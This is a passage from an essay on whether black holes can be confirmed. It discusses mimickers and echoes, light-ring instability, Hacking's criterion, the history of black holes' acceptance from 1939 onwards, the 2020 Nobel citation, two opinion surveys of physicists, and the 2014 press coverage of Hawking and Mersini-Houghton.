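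Sharma, Chakravarti and Sarkar (2026), in *Quasinormal Ringdown and Echoes in Accreting Exotic Compact Objects*, simulated waves around a black hole mimicker that is gaining mass. The echoes weakened, then vanished once the growing horizon had enclosed the mimicker's surface, after which the object vibrated like an ordinary black hole. Abedi reports that Guo and Mathur similarly concluded that, for surfaces at the Planck length, the infalling energy forms a trapped surface outside the reflecting one, so no echo escapes.

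These results give a reason why even a reflecting mimicker might produce no detectable signal, which is that it has become a black hole. They therefore help Bergamaschi less than they seem to. To keep a mimicker with a tiny ε, a physicist has to assume that general relativity fails near its surface, as supporters of fuzzballs do. Bergamaschi says that general relativity itself limits what observers can confirm, but the argument depends on mimickers that could hardly survive if general relativity were true.

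### Whether light rings destroy mimickers

Cardoso, Crispino and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that mimickers last. The height of the barrier that light must cross to move inwards or outwards is proportional to

V(r) = f(r)/r²,

where √f is the rate at which a clock at radius r runs, compared with one far away. Outside the object f is 1 − R/r, and V has a peak at one and a half Schwarzschild radii, which is the light ring. In a black hole, V then falls to zero at the horizon. An object without a horizon has a centre where clocks still run, so f stays above zero and V rises towards infinity as r shrinks to nothing. Between the centre and the peak there must be a dip, and light can circle there stably, like a ball rolling in a valley.

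Waves that get into the valley leak out extremely slowly, and the time they take grows exponentially as their pattern gets finer. Cardoso and colleagues conjectured that the trapped waves would break up the object's outer layers, much as a thin stream of water breaks into drops. The object might then throw off mass until it was too large to have a light ring, or it might form small black holes that swallowed it. Either way, any object that still had a light ring would be a black hole.

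They presented this as a conjecture and noted a possible exception, since friction inside the object might damp the waves first. Other writers have been less careful. Eckart and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that dark stars which do not collapse "can be shown to be unstable". According to *Superradiance* (2015), a review of how waves draw energy from rotating bodies, observing a light ring would be "conclusive evidence" for black holes.

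Later work supports part of the conjecture. *Light ring stability in ultra-compact objects* (2017) proves that if a smooth object formed by ordinary collapse has a light ring, and its matter meets a standard energy condition, it must also have a stable light ring. In *Exotic Compact Objects and the Fate of the Light-Ring Instability* (2022), Cunha, Herdeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of rotating star made of hypothetical particles. One kind expanded until it had no light rings, and the other collapsed into a black hole.

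A light ring does not prove that an object is a black hole. *Long-term Stable Nonlinear Evolutions of Ultracompact Black-Hole Mimickers* (Marks, 2025) reports simulations of boson stars that have light rings and remain stable. *Late-time echoes from planar wave-packet scattering by an ultracompact star* (Deng and He, 2026) reviews these and other results and concludes that an object's fate depends on what it is made of.

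But Bergamaschi's argument requires stable objects with an ε of almost zero, so the stable examples don't help it much. Cardoso and Pani expect boson stars to have an ε of around one, which makes them relatively easy to distinguish from black holes. Even a light ring requires an ε below 0.5.

Rotation can make such objects unstable. Close to a fast-rotating one, everything must turn with it, and trapped waves can grow by taking energy from its rotation. In *Tests for the existence of horizons through gravitational wave echoes* (2017), Cardoso and Pani estimate that for an object of 60 solar masses with an ε of about 10⁻⁴³, the instability develops in less than three and a half days if the spin is more than about 20 per cent of the maximum. A surface that absorbs enough of the waves can prevent this, but the more it absorbs, the more it behaves like a horizon.

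Mimickers must also cover an enormous range of masses. The Kerr solution applies equally well to five solar masses and to five billion. Matter usually has a characteristic scale, so Cardoso and Pani consider it extremely difficult for a material body to span that range. *Testing the nature of dark compact objects with gravitational waves* (Maggio, Pani and Raposo, 2021) states that in Einstein's theory any compact object above a few solar masses must be a black hole, and that an exception would imply new physics or exotic matter. Physicists have other reasons to expect new physics, so these arguments don't rule mimickers out, but they do justify giving those with a tiny ε a low probability.

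### Confirmation as support and as proof

"Confirm" can mean to make a claim more probable, or to prove it. Suppose a physicist gives an object a 90 per cent chance of being a black hole. The physicist gives a 9 per cent chance to mimickers that a feasible observation would expose, and 1 per cent to mimickers that none ever could. Astronomers then make every feasible observation and find no sign of a surface. The chance that the object is a black hole rises to

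0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 98.9 per cent.

The observations have confirmed the black hole in the sense of supporting it, but they have not proved it. They can't change the 90 to 1 odds between a black hole and a hidden mimicker, because both predict the same data. Those odds depend on how plausible hidden mimickers are, which the arguments about infalling matter and instability address. Bergamaschi says such arguments do not alter the conclusion, but that is true only if confirmation means proof.

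If "confirm" does mean "prove", observations can confirm hardly anything. Nobody can rule out that a table is something else that will look, weigh and feel like a table for as long as anyone examines it. Bergamaschi accepts a similar result for the curvature of spacetime, saying that the 1919 eclipse measurements tested how the Sun bends light but did not prove that spacetime is curved.

Bergamaschi could reply that black holes are a special case, since a doubter can always saw the table in half, whereas no finite test can establish an exact event horizon. This difference is real, but it comes from requiring the horizon to be exact. Cardoso and Pani mention the principle that all bodies fall at the same rate, which experiments have tested to one part in 10¹⁵. No experiment can show that the difference in rates is exactly zero, so physicists report the limit without concluding that falling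 is unconfirmed. Cardoso and Pani recommend treating horizons the same way, by asking how close to a horizon the observations reach rather than whether there is one.

Bergamaschi also borrows Karl Popper's example of the black swan. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and one clear echo would refute the claim that every candidate is a black hole. But a single black hole would make the claim "black holes exist" true, just as a single black swan proves that black swans exist. It is hard, though, to be sure that any given candidate is a black hole.

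### Which claims the argument affects

The argument doesn't affect claim 1, because a mimicker with a tiny ε is also a dark, compact mass. It doesn't affect claim 2 either, because that claim requires a match with the Kerr solution only within the accuracy of the measurements, and the mimicker is designed to match it that closely.

The argument affects only one part of Claim 3, the statement that the objects have no surface. Observations can make a surface seem less and less likely, but they can't exclude one at every possible ε. The other part, that light from inside a certain radius stays trapped, is unaffected because such a mimicker could also trap that light for as long as anyone could observe.

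Bergamaschi is right about claim 4, at least if confirmation means proof. Even if nothing else could mimic a black hole, no finite observation could prove the claim, because the location of an event horizon depends on the whole future. Outside observers cannot test claim 5.

The conclusion that nobody can confirm black holes therefore depends on the first premise, that a black hole by definition has an exact event horizon. If, as Unruh told Curiel, a black hole is whatever traps light for a very long time, most of the obstacle to confirming one disappears.

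### Hacking's criterion

The philosopher Ian Hacking raised an older doubt that extends to claim 1. In a 1983 book, he argued that the best reason to believe in something unobservable is that people can use it to act on something else, and that merely experimenting on it is not enough. Physicists searching for free quarks had changed the electric charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. They were using electrons as a tool, so Hacking concluded that electrons are real, whatever happens to the theories about them.

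In 1989 Hacking argued that we lack the reason to believe in black holes that we have for entities we can manipulate in experiments, because nobody can use a black hole to act on something else. Allzén (2023) reports in *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* that Hacking concluded we can be no more than constructive empiricists about astrophysics, van Fraassen's position.

Dudley Shapere replied in 1993 that "using" a thing can mean either manipulating it or employing it in an investigation. Astronomers can't move Sagittarius A*, but they employed its gravity when they tested Einstein's theory on the light of the star S2. Black holes can therefore be tools of a sort, in the second sense. But chemists also employed phlogiston in their explanations, and Hacking had insisted on manipulation because successful explanations can turn out to be false.

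Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl also reply that Hacking's criterion would exclude every star in the night sky, which looks more like a fault in the criterion than a reason to doubt the stars. They add that our distance from black holes is an accident of where we live. If one were nearby, engineers could swing a spacecraft round it to gain speed, as they already do with planets, and could in principle extract energy from its rotation. The nearest known candidates are at least 470 parsecs (about 1,500 light-years) away. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, had covered about 0.0007 parsecs in 45 years, and at that speed would take some 30 million years to reach them.

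Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl also describe an experiment that may meet Hacking's standard. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues used light from distant quasars, the very bright centres of some galaxies, to choose the settings of their instruments in a test of quantum mechanics. Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl conclude that people have already used these objects to manipulate parts of an experiment, but add that someone could still doubt that the objects are black holes. The experiment leaves room for this doubt because it needed old and unpredictable light, and any source of such light would have worked.

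Like Hacking, Nancy Cartwright and Anjan Chakravartty believe in entities more readily than in theories. Cartwright thinks we should believe in the most probable cause of an effect. Chakravartty thinks we should believe in the properties that causal processes connect to our instruments, and stay undecided about those that only a theory supplies. Allzén argues that neither position allows belief in black holes. But Chakravartty's distinction seems to suit the five claims well. The mass of Sagittarius A* affects the motion of S2, which telescopes detect, whereas no causal process connects a singularity to any instrument. On that reading, a person could believe claim 1 while staying undecided about claim 5.

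Being able to manipulate a thing is an excellent reason to believe it exists, but it is far too strict as a requirement, since it would rule out belief in nearly everything beyond the solar system.

### Direct and indirect observation

Eckart and colleagues say that astronomers can observe supermassive black holes only indirectly. Whether this matters depends on what "indirect" means. In 1982, Shapere proposed that an observation is direct if information travels from the source to the detector without interference. His main example was the centre of the Sun. Light from there scatters for many thousands of years before it leaves the surface, and loses nearly all trace of where it began. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, fly straight out. By this definition, a detector that catches them observes the Sun's centre directly, even though nobody sees it.

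An isolated black hole gives off no signal apart from Hawking radiation, which is far too weak to detect. Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl point out that when gas or a second black hole is close by, the system gives off light or gravitational waves that carry information about the spacetime just outside the black hole. Gravitational waves meet Shapere's condition especially well because they pass through matter almost undisturbed. The objection that astronomers observe only the gas or the waves would also imply that nobody observes a table, since people see a table only by the light that bounces off it.

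This reply works for the outside of the object, and so for claims 1 and 2. Even there, Shapere's definition of direct observation relies on theories of the source, the signal's journey and the detector. The philosopher Jamee Elder has argued that LIGO detects gravitational waves directly but the merging black holes only indirectly, because researchers need models to infer them. The reply doesn't work for an exact event horizon, because no signal from it can reach anyone outside.

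Zhang accepts that a distant observer can never have direct evidence of an event horizon, but denies that science requires it. Nobody has isolated a quark, yet few physicists doubt that quarks exist. He proposes accepting black holes if they explain both old and new observations, no evidence contradicts them, they could have formed in a reasonable way, and no rival does as well. A mimicker whose surface lies just outside where the horizon would be would match the observations by design. It would do worse on formation, because nobody has shown how a collapsing star would stop a Planck length short of its horizon and stay there.

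### Atoms around 1900

Philosophers call a choice between theories underdetermined when the evidence fits more than one of them. Eckart and colleagues suggest that black holes may be the prototype of this problem in astronomy. They find it odd to collect evidence ever closer to a boundary that nobody can observe, and ask when there will be enough of it. They also note that people have long asked such questions, mostly about very small things.

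Atoms are the best-known example. The physicist Ernst Mach is said to have asked people who believed in them, "Have you seen one?", and nobody had. Ostwald, another doubter, had changed his mind by 1909, partly because of Perrin's work. No single experiment had excluded every alternative to atoms, but anyone proposing one had to explain why Perrin's methods agreed.

Claim 1 has support similar to that for atoms, because stellar orbits, flares and the near stillness of the radio source all point to the same compact mass. The comparison is weaker for claim 3, because most of the evidence is the absence of a glow or an echo. Atoms also became easier to investigate. In 1989 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer moved single atoms on a metal surface, which would meet even Hacking's standard, but nobody expects to do anything comparable with a black hole.

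## How physicists came to accept black holes and what they still dispute

Einstein argued that black holes could not exist, even though his theory predicts them. Relativists were confident about them by the late 1960s, but astronomers took another two or three decades to agree.

### Two papers from 1939

In 1939 Einstein imagined a round swarm of bodies, each kept from falling inwards by its motion on a circular orbit. Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that the argument depends on how fast the bodies have to move. For a body circling a mass with Schwarzschild radius R, somebody hovering at the same distance r would measure a speed of

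v = c√(R / (2(r − R))).

A particle in a circular orbit at three Schwarzschild radii moves at half the speed of light, and at one and a half it would have to move at the speed of light. Matter cannot move that fast, so a swarm of orbiting particles cannot be that small. Einstein concluded that "Schwarzschild singularities", his name for what physicists now call the horizon, "do not exist in physical reality". He expected more general cases to give the same result.

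In *Black holes*, Malec (2018) calls Einstein's proof correct for stationary systems, but the proof doesn't cover matter that is already falling. If orbital motion cannot hold the swarm up, the swarm may collapse. Norton also cites two mergers of a neutron star with a black hole, detected ten days apart in January 2020, as evidence that bodies fall through horizons. The gap in Einstein's reasoning is a better objection to his conclusion than the mergers are, because researchers used general relativity to interpret those signals.

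Einstein had long mistrusted the Schwarzschild radius. In Paris in 1922, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked him what would happen if a mass shrank to that radius, and Einstein said it would be a disaster for the theory. Two days later he presented a calculation by Schwarzschild showing that the pressure at the centre of a star of uniform density becomes infinite before the star gets that small. This too shows only that such a star could not remain static.

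Einstein called the radius R a singularity because the factor 1/(1 − R/r) in the equations becomes infinite at r = R. Physicists now attribute this infinity to the coordinates, which fail at the horizon much as longitude fails at the North Pole. Georges Lemaître had shown this in 1933. Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, denies that Einstein made a beginner's mistake. Einstein treated the equations as primary and the geometry as an optional aid, and no coordinate change he considered legitimate would remove the infinity.

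In *On Continued Gravitational Contraction* (1939), published a month before Einstein's paper, Robert Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder calculated what happens to a star that nothing holds up. They assumed that the star was a perfect sphere with no rotation and no pressure. A distant observer would see it shrink ever more slowly towards its Schwarzschild radius while its light grew redder and fainter. An observer falling with the matter would pass the point of no return after a finite time. They put this time at about a day for a star that starts with the density of water, though their equations give about fifteen minutes.

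In the first detailed calculation of a star collapsing into a black hole, they left out pressure. They believed that including it would not change the main features of the collapse, provided the star was heavy enough. But they doubted the singularity. If the density became infinite, they wrote, their description of the matter must have left out "some essential physical fact" that would smooth the infinity away.

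Few people took notice of Oppenheimer and Snyder's argument. Celotti and colleagues point out that Peter Bergmann's textbook on relativity, published three years later, devotes a page to Einstein's argument and does not mention theirs. Many physicists found the idea of total collapse absurd. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington had said that some natural law ought to stop a star "from behaving in this absurd way". He was responding to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's discovery that a white dwarf above a certain mass cannot support itself.

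### Why relativists became confident

A serious objection to Oppenheimer and Snyder's result was that they had assumed perfect symmetry. In a lumpy or rotating star, the infalling matter might miss the centre and fly out again. According to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Physics 2020* (2020), the Soviet physicists Evgeny Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov claimed in 1963 that singularities do not form under realistic conditions. The American physicist John Wheeler wondered whether a collapsing star might turn entirely into radiation.

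Relativists answered these worries within a few years. Between 1958 and 1960 David Finkelstein, George Szekeres and Martin Kruskal found coordinates that run smoothly through the horizon, and this time their colleagues paid attention. In 1965 Penrose's theorem removed the assumption of symmetry. Erik Curiel spoke to people who had worked with Wheeler at Princeton and with Dennis Sciama at Cambridge, and he reports that nobody in those groups doubted that black holes existed.

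Physicists also argued that a black hole could form without a collapsing star. The relativist Robert Geroch points out that if the stars of the Milky Way drifted together, they would be inside their joint Schwarzschild radius long before they had to collide. A hundred billion stars like the Sun have a joint Schwarzschild radius of about 300 billion kilometres. Spread evenly through a ball of that radius, they would be about 100 million kilometres apart, or some seventy times the Sun's diameter, so no unknown state of matter could prevent a horizon from forming. This is a strong reply to the claim that black holes are physically absurd, but it doesn't show that any exist.

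### Why astronomers held back

Astronomers had a reason of their own to consider black holes. In 1963 Maarten Schmidt found that 3C 273, which looked like a faint blue star, was far outside the Milky Way and therefore about a thousand times as bright as our whole galaxy. Other such objects, called quasars, changed in brightness within days or even hours, so their light had to come from a small region. A source this bright also has to be very heavy to stay below the Eddington limit, which is about 1.3 × 10³¹ watts for each solar mass. 3C 273 gives off at least 10⁴⁰ watts, which requires

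10⁴⁰ / (1.3 × 10³¹) ≈ 770 million solar masses.

Fred Hoyle and William Fowler suggested that quasars were gigantic stars, but such stars would be too unstable to last. In 1964, Edwin Salpeter and Yakov Zel'dovich independently proposed that gas falling towards a giant black hole powered quasars. Matter can release 6 to 42 per cent of its mass as energy as it falls in, depending on the black hole's spin, whereas nuclear fusion releases less than 1 per cent.

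This became the standard model of quasars, but many astronomers were still uneasy about it. In his 1972 textbook *Gravitation and Cosmology*, the physicist Steven Weinberg cited Penrose but was highly sceptical that real stars collapse inside their Schwarzschild radius. He also suggested that black holes had little to do with quasars. Even Wheeler was cautious when writing for a wide audience of physicists. In *Introducing the black hole*, published in January 1971, he and Ruffini listed quasars, pulsars and neutron stars as recent arrivals in physics and asked whether the black hole would be next.

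Black holes met resistance partly because astronomers could not hope to locate an event horizon with a telescope, and partly because black holes seemed too strange. They seemed less strange as astronomers found other strange objects. Malec thinks the discovery of neutron stars, which are almost as dense as a black hole of the Sun's mass would be, made black holes seem less absurd. By the 1980s the relativists had lost patience. Robert Wald used to warn astronomers visiting the University of Chicago not to call black holes "exotic" in their talks, because Chandrasekhar would interrupt and scold them.

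### Cygnus X-1 and Hawking's bet

The first strong candidate was Cygnus X-1, a bright source of X-rays discovered in 1964. A massive blue star orbits an unseen companion every 5.6 days. The X-rays flicker in as little as a thousandth of a second, so the companion must be very small, either a neutron star or a black hole. Astronomers needed to know its mass to tell which it was.

The star's period and speed show only that the companion has at least a quarter of the Sun's mass. To narrow this down, astronomers had to estimate the blue star's mass and the tilt of its orbit. Typical values gave a companion of 9 to 15 solar masses, far too heavy for a neutron star. But a blue star of this kind can be much lighter than usual without looking any different. The smallest mass that could account for its brightness implied a companion of at least 3.3 solar masses, only just above the usual limit for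 a neutron star. Some astronomers also suggested that the system contained a third body.

In December 1974 Stephen Hawking bet the relativist Kip Thorne that Cygnus X-1 did not contain a black hole, although he thought it probably did. He explained in *A Brief History of Time* (1988) that the bet was an insurance policy. If black holes did not exist, much of his work would have been wasted, but he would at least win a magazine subscription. He wrote that he and Thorne had been about 80 per cent certain of the black hole when they made the bet, and about 95 per cent certain by 1988. This raised the odds from 4:1 to 19:1, as would evidence about five times more probable if the black hole was there than if it was not.

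Hawking conceded in 1990. In a later edition he said that the situation with Cygnus X-1 had not changed much, but that there was now a great deal of other evidence for black holes. It was reasonable for this evidence to change his mind, because if other heavy, compact objects are black holes, the one in Cygnus X-1 is more likely to be one too. In 2021 James Miller-Jones and colleagues used a better measurement of the distance to Cygnus X-1 to calculate that the object has a mass of about 21 Suns, which is far too high for a neutron star, the earlier concern.

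### When the doubters came round

Malec judges that the observational evidence for black holes was convincing by the mid-1990s. In 1995 Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues tracked clouds of water vapour circling the centre of the galaxy NGC 4258, and found about 37 million solar masses in a space too small for a long-lived cluster of stars. Curiel places near-unanimous agreement later, in the early 2000s, after Reinhard Genzel, Andreas Eckart and Andrea Ghez had spent a decade following stars around Sagittarius A*. Each date is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed opinion at the time.

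In their 1999 review, Celotti and colleagues saw little alternative to black holes for the best candidates at the centres of galaxies, and said black holes had become "perhaps the least exotic" explanation. They were less sure about the lighter candidates, because the case for those depends on the maximum mass of a neutron star. The usual limit of 3.2 solar masses rests on several assumptions, and they worked out what happens when those assumptions are relaxed.

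| Assumptions about the star | Maximum mass (Suns) |
|---|---|
| Usual assumptions | 3.2 |
| Sound may travel faster than light inside it | 5.3 |
| Physicists understand its matter only up to about a third of the density of an atomic nucleus | 6.8 |
| Both of these | 11.4 |
| Both, and the star spins as fast as it can | 14 |

The best estimate of the unseen object's mass in V404 Cygni was then 12 solar masses, so even this candidate was not entirely certain to be a black hole. Celotti and colleagues did not think it was a neutron star, because realistic models stay close to the usual mass limit and the last row combines every assumption that could raise it. But they did not consider the lighter objects proved to be black holes beyond reasonable doubt.

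### The wording of the 2020 Nobel Prize

Neither citation for the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics describes the discovery of a black hole. Penrose received half of the prize for discovering that "black hole formation is a robust prediction of the general theory of relativity", which concerns what a theory predicts. Genzel and Ghez shared the other half for discovering "a supermassive compact object at the centre of our galaxy", which is claim 1, that there is a dark, compact mass at a known place.

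The Nobel Committee for Physics does not directly explain this wording, but its account of the evidence suggests the reason. It describes the object as "compatible with" a black hole and notes that the stars' orbits probe it no closer than several hundred Schwarzschild radii. Flares of hot gas come within three to five radii, and the committee counts them as strong additional support for a black hole. The committee ends by calling it "an open question" how closely the structure of a black hole with an event horizon matches general relativity's predictions.

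The committee was therefore confident of claim 1, thought that the evidence favoured a black hole, and left the details of the horizon open. It wasn't expressing doubt about the object, but its caution is striking because Malec had suggested that the 2017 prize, for the detection of gravitational waves, could be seen as the committee's recognition that black holes exist. The 2020 citation credits Genzel and Ghez with what they measured, so it would remain true even if Sagittarius A* turned out to have no horizon.

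### Two surveys of what physicists think

In August 2024, Chen and colleagues surveyed participants at the Copenhagen conference on black holes. They wrote the questions, the organisers approved them, and participants picked up the forms in the lobby. Of the 151 listed attendees, 85 returned a form. The main results exclude anyone who ticked more than one answer to a question, which leaves 77 answers to each of the two questions below.

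The Big Mysteries Survey was much larger and less specialised. The American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* ran it online from 28 July to 9 September 2025, and 1,675 people chose to take part. Afshordi and colleagues describe the result as a snapshot because the respondents were not a random sample of physicists.

| Answer | Copenhagen, 2024 | Big Mysteries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens to infalling matter?** | | |
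| It is crushed into a singularity | 29% | 40.5% |
| It becomes, or meets, a fuzzball | 16% | 14.3% |
| It bounces out into our universe | 12% | 4.9% |
| It bounces out into another universe | 10% | 6.4% |
| Other | 26% | 16.6% |
| No opinion | 8% | 17.3% |
| **What happens to the information?** | | |
| It is lost for good | 22% | 18.8% |
| Hawking radiation preserves it | 27% | 30.5% |
| A remnant preserves it | 26% | 23.7% |
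| Other | 14% | 10.4% |
| No opinion | 10% | 16.6% |

The singularity was the most popular answer in both surveys, but it did not get a majority in either. At Copenhagen, 38 per cent chose one of the three alternatives, more than chose the singularity. In the larger survey, only about 26 per cent chose the singularity.

The gap between 29 and 40.5 per cent is weak evidence of a difference in opinion. The Copenhagen figure represents 22 people. It would have been 64 per cent if all the participants whose answers are missing from the table had chosen the singularity, and 15 per cent if none had. The questions also differed. The Copenhagen question was about what is likely to happen to matter that falls into a black hole, while the later survey's question was about what happens to it "upon crossing this horizon". Some respondents took the later wording literally and wrote under "Other" that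 nothing special happens at that moment, which is what general relativity predicts and is consistent with a singularity further in.

Physicists disagree about whether information about what fell into a black hole will survive into the very distant future. In quantum theory, a system's exact state at one time fixes its state at every other time, so in principle somebody could reconstruct a burnt book from the smoke and ash. Hawking's calculation implied that the radiation from a black hole carries no such record of what fell in, so the record is lost if the black hole evaporates completely. The alternatives are that the radiation does carry the record, or that evaporation stops and leaves a tiny remnant that holds it. Slightly more than half of the respondents in each survey thought the information survives, but they disagreed about how.

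Afshordi and colleagues say that 18.8 per cent of the Copenhagen respondents thought the information was lost. That figure comes from their own survey, and they probably repeated it by mistake. The original Copenhagen table shows 17 of 77 votes, or 22 per cent. Including people who gave several answers makes it 20 per cent.

In the Big Mysteries Survey, people who thought Hawking radiation preserves information were more likely than respondents overall to choose string theory as the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. Of the 508 who held that view, 172 (34 per cent) chose string theory, compared with 19 per cent of all respondents. This is to be expected when no observation can yet settle the matter and people have to rely on the theory they find most promising.

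### The question neither survey asked

Neither survey included a question about whether black holes exist. The Copenhagen survey had one about how supermassive black holes form, which presupposes that they exist. In the later survey, the question about infalling matter began with the words "When a black hole gobbles up a star or planet or spaceship". One possible answer was that a black hole is really a fuzzball and has no event horizon. The 237 people who chose it rejected claim 4, but the answer they chose still used the term "black hole" for the object.

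Both surveys were meant to cover controversial subjects, so the lack of a question about whether black holes exist suggests that the survey designers did not consider it controversial. That is some evidence of agreement, but it is indirect and comes from a handful of people, two of whom worked on both surveys. It doesn't show whether 95 or 99.9 per cent of physicists accept claim 1. A respondent who doubted that black holes exist could only have chosen "Other" or "No opinion", or skipped the question. Afshordi and colleagues read the comments written under "Other" and do not list doubts about existence among the common themes.

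The choice of questions also limits what the disagreements show, because a survey of disputed questions will find disputes even if its respondents agree about everything else. To measure agreement about black holes, researchers would have to ask people how confident they are in each of the five claims.

The surveys' questions about the Big Bang followed the same pattern. The larger survey described the Big Bang as firmly established by observations, then asked what the term means. In both surveys, about 68 per cent said it means the universe evolved from a hot, dense state, which leaves open whether time had a beginning. Only 11 per cent at Copenhagen and about 20 per cent in the larger survey took it to mean that time began with a singularity.

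## How doubts about the model are reported as doubts about the object

On 22 January 2014 Stephen Hawking posted a two-page paper online. Within a week, news outlets around the world were reporting that he had said there are no black holes. He had denied only claim 4, that black holes have an exact event horizon. Later that year, a much more sweeping claim by the physicist Laura Mersini-Houghton produced very similar headlines.

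### What Hawking wrote

In *Information Preservation and Weather Forecasting for Black Holes* (2014), Hawking replied to the argument that a firewall of high-energy particles surrounds an old black hole. He proposed instead that a collapsing star produces an apparent horizon, which traps light for a time, but never an event horizon.

One of Hawking's arguments uses a symmetry called CPT. Physicists expect the laws of nature to stay the same if one swaps particles for antiparticles, mirrors space and runs time backwards. Hawking imagined a black hole in a kind of curved space that confines its contents like a box. Radiation there occasionally condenses into a black hole, which later evaporates back into radiation. If CPT holds, evaporation is formation in reverse, apart from the swap and the reflection. An event horizon is inconsistent with this reversal, because things can cross it inwards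 but never outwards.

Hawking concluded that black holes do not exist, if the term means "regimes from which light can't escape to infinity", but he added that there are "apparent horizons which persist for a period of time". He suggested redefining black holes as "metastable bound states of the gravitational field", which last a long time but not for ever.

This does not affect claim 1. Hawking also kept claim 2, since he wrote that the space outside a collapsed object approaches the Kerr solution. Claim 3 still holds if the apparent horizon lasts about as long as evaporation takes, which is at least 10⁶⁷ years for a black hole of one solar mass or more. He did not discuss the singularity, though he expected the interior to be chaotic.

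The proposal was not new. *Les Houches Lectures on Black Holes* had already pointed out in 1995 that there was no evidence for event horizons as opposed to apparent ones, and that getting any would require following a black hole to the end of its evaporation. *Thermality of the Hawking flux* (2014) quotes Hawking himself as saying in 2004 that "a true event horizon never forms, just an apparent horizon".

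### From the paper to the headlines

Two days after Hawking posted the paper, *Nature* published a news article by Zeeya Merali headlined "Stephen Hawking: 'There are no black holes'", which *Scientific American* later reprinted. The headline quotes the first half of Hawking's sentence but leaves out the qualifier that follows. Merali's opening sentence added "at least not in the sense we usually imagine", and the article later quoted Hawking's sentence with its qualifier.

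Merali's article was less accurate about Hawking's reasons. She wrote that quantum effects make spacetime fluctuate too wildly for a sharp boundary to exist, an argument Hawking doesn't make in his paper. Joseph Polchinski, one of the physicists behind the firewall argument, objected that such violent fluctuations are too rare. Don Page, a former collaborator of Hawking's, raised a more relevant problem. He found Hawking's picture reasonable but warned that even a temporary apparent horizon might lead to the same firewall paradox.

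Physics Today's *When Stephen Hawking talks, people listen* (2014) lists reports from India, Africa, Australia, the Middle East and the United States. The Malaysia Chronicle's headline began "SHOCK FOR SCIENCE BUFFS!" Many outlets used a headline like *Nature*'s and then qualified it in the subheading or the text. In the *New Yorker*, the satirist Andy Borowitz had a politician warn of "the danger inherent in listening to scientists", a joke that works only if Hawking had taken back his life's work.

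Physicists soon published corrections. Lewis (2014), in *Grey is the new black hole*, wrote that "Astrophysical black holes still happily exist", and that Hawking was rejecting only the purely classical kind. Strassler (2014), in *Did Hawking Say "There Are No Black Holes"?*, accused the media of leaving out the clause that made sense of the remark. The accusation was fair to many headlines, but *Nature*'s article had printed the clause. Strassler also pointed out that the proposal would not change the astrophysics of black holes, and that Hawking had offered no equations to support it.

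Jacobson's *What Hawking meant when he said 'there are no black holes'* (2014) reported Polchinski's reminder that astronomers had been observing black holes for decades. Michael Moyer's *What Stephen Hawking Really Meant*, published in Scientific American in April, explained that everyone still agreed about the astrophysical objects, but it introduced mistakes of its own. Moyer described Hawking's black hole as having both an apparent horizon and an event horizon, although Hawking had proposed doing without the event horizon. He also wrote that somebody would need hundreds of trillions of years to see that black holes are not strictly black, which is too short by a factor of about 10⁵² for a black hole of one solar mass.

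### How far Hawking's wording was to blame

One reader of Strassler's article objected that physicists could hardly blame journalists for reporting what Hawking had said. The reader argued that, according to the paper, black holes as Hawking had always described them to the public do not exist.

This objection has some force. Hawking could have written that there are no event horizons, as he more or less had in 2004. *Black Holes without Event Horizons* (2008) makes a similar point in its title while still calling the objects black holes. It considers a universe with only temporary trapping horizons and finds that such a universe could account for everything astronomers have observed about black holes. Hawking's own usage was also inconsistent. He proposed redefining black holes, which implies that there is something to redefine, and his last paragraph still refers to "the event horizon".

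In his defence, he was writing for specialists, and he qualified the denial in the same sentence. Under the textbook definition, the denial follows directly. Other physicists write this way too. Chapline's 2014 letter *A final note on the existence of event horizons* states that from the point of view of quantum mechanics "black holes cannot exist".

In the volume by Buoninfante and colleagues, Visser quotes Hawking's statements from 2004 and 2014 and remarks that one can imagine how parts of the popular press mangled them. Headline writers bear most of the blame, since they had the whole sentence in front of them. But Hawking also chose the wording that was easiest to misquote, even though anything he wrote about black holes was likely to reach the newspapers.

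### Mersini-Houghton's collapsing stars

Mersini-Houghton argued in 2014 that collapsing stars never form a horizon of either kind. Physicists usually ignore Hawking radiation when they calculate how a star collapses, because it is so weak. She argued that the star produces this radiation during the collapse, and that it becomes strong enough to stop it.

Mersini-Houghton's first paper, *Backreaction of Hawking Radiation on a Gravitationally Collapsing Star I* (2014), used a uniform star in a bath of radiation. For the second, *Back-reaction of the Hawking radiation flux on a gravitationally collapsing star II* (2014), she used a less idealised star, and Harald Pfeiffer solved the equations on a computer. In this model, radiation carries energy away from the star while an equal flow of negative energy enters it, reducing its mass and therefore its Schwarzschild radius. At first the star collapses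 almost exactly as Oppenheimer and Snyder calculated. Just before its surface reaches the Schwarzschild radius, the radiation surges, the mass drops and the collapse reverses.

If Mersini-Houghton is right, claims 4 and 5 are false, and so is the part of claim 3 that denies a surface. She departs much further from the standard picture than Hawking does, because these stars would not have even an apparent horizon. But claim 1 would still be true. She writes that, to a distant observer, the stars "would not look much different from a black hole", because gravity slows everything that happens near the surface.

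UNC-Chapel Hill's press release, *Carolina's Laura Mersini-Houghton shows that black holes do not exist*, was far bolder. It said Mersini-Houghton had "proven, mathematically" that black holes cannot form, and that the dying star swells and explodes. But the simulation did not show an explosion. The program failed when the star had lost half its mass, so nobody knows what the model predicts after that. In a revised version of the paper, she also accepts that the reversal may not hold once somebody works out how the radiation spreads inside the star.

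The explosion matters to claim 1 because if heavy stars blew themselves apart instead of collapsing, astronomers would need another explanation for the dark masses they observe. Matthew Francis raised this problem in *Black Holes Exist. So Does Bad Science* (The Daily Beast, 2014). He thought the paper would have escaped notice without the press release. He also found it strange that the university questioned whether the Big Bang had happened, since the paper does not discuss it.

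Some journalists reported the claim as fact, as in Universe Today's *There Are No Such Things As Black Holes*, while others attributed it, as in The Week's *Physics professor says she has proof that black holes don't exist*. The Week's headline is accurate about what she said, but it doesn't indicate that other experts disagreed.

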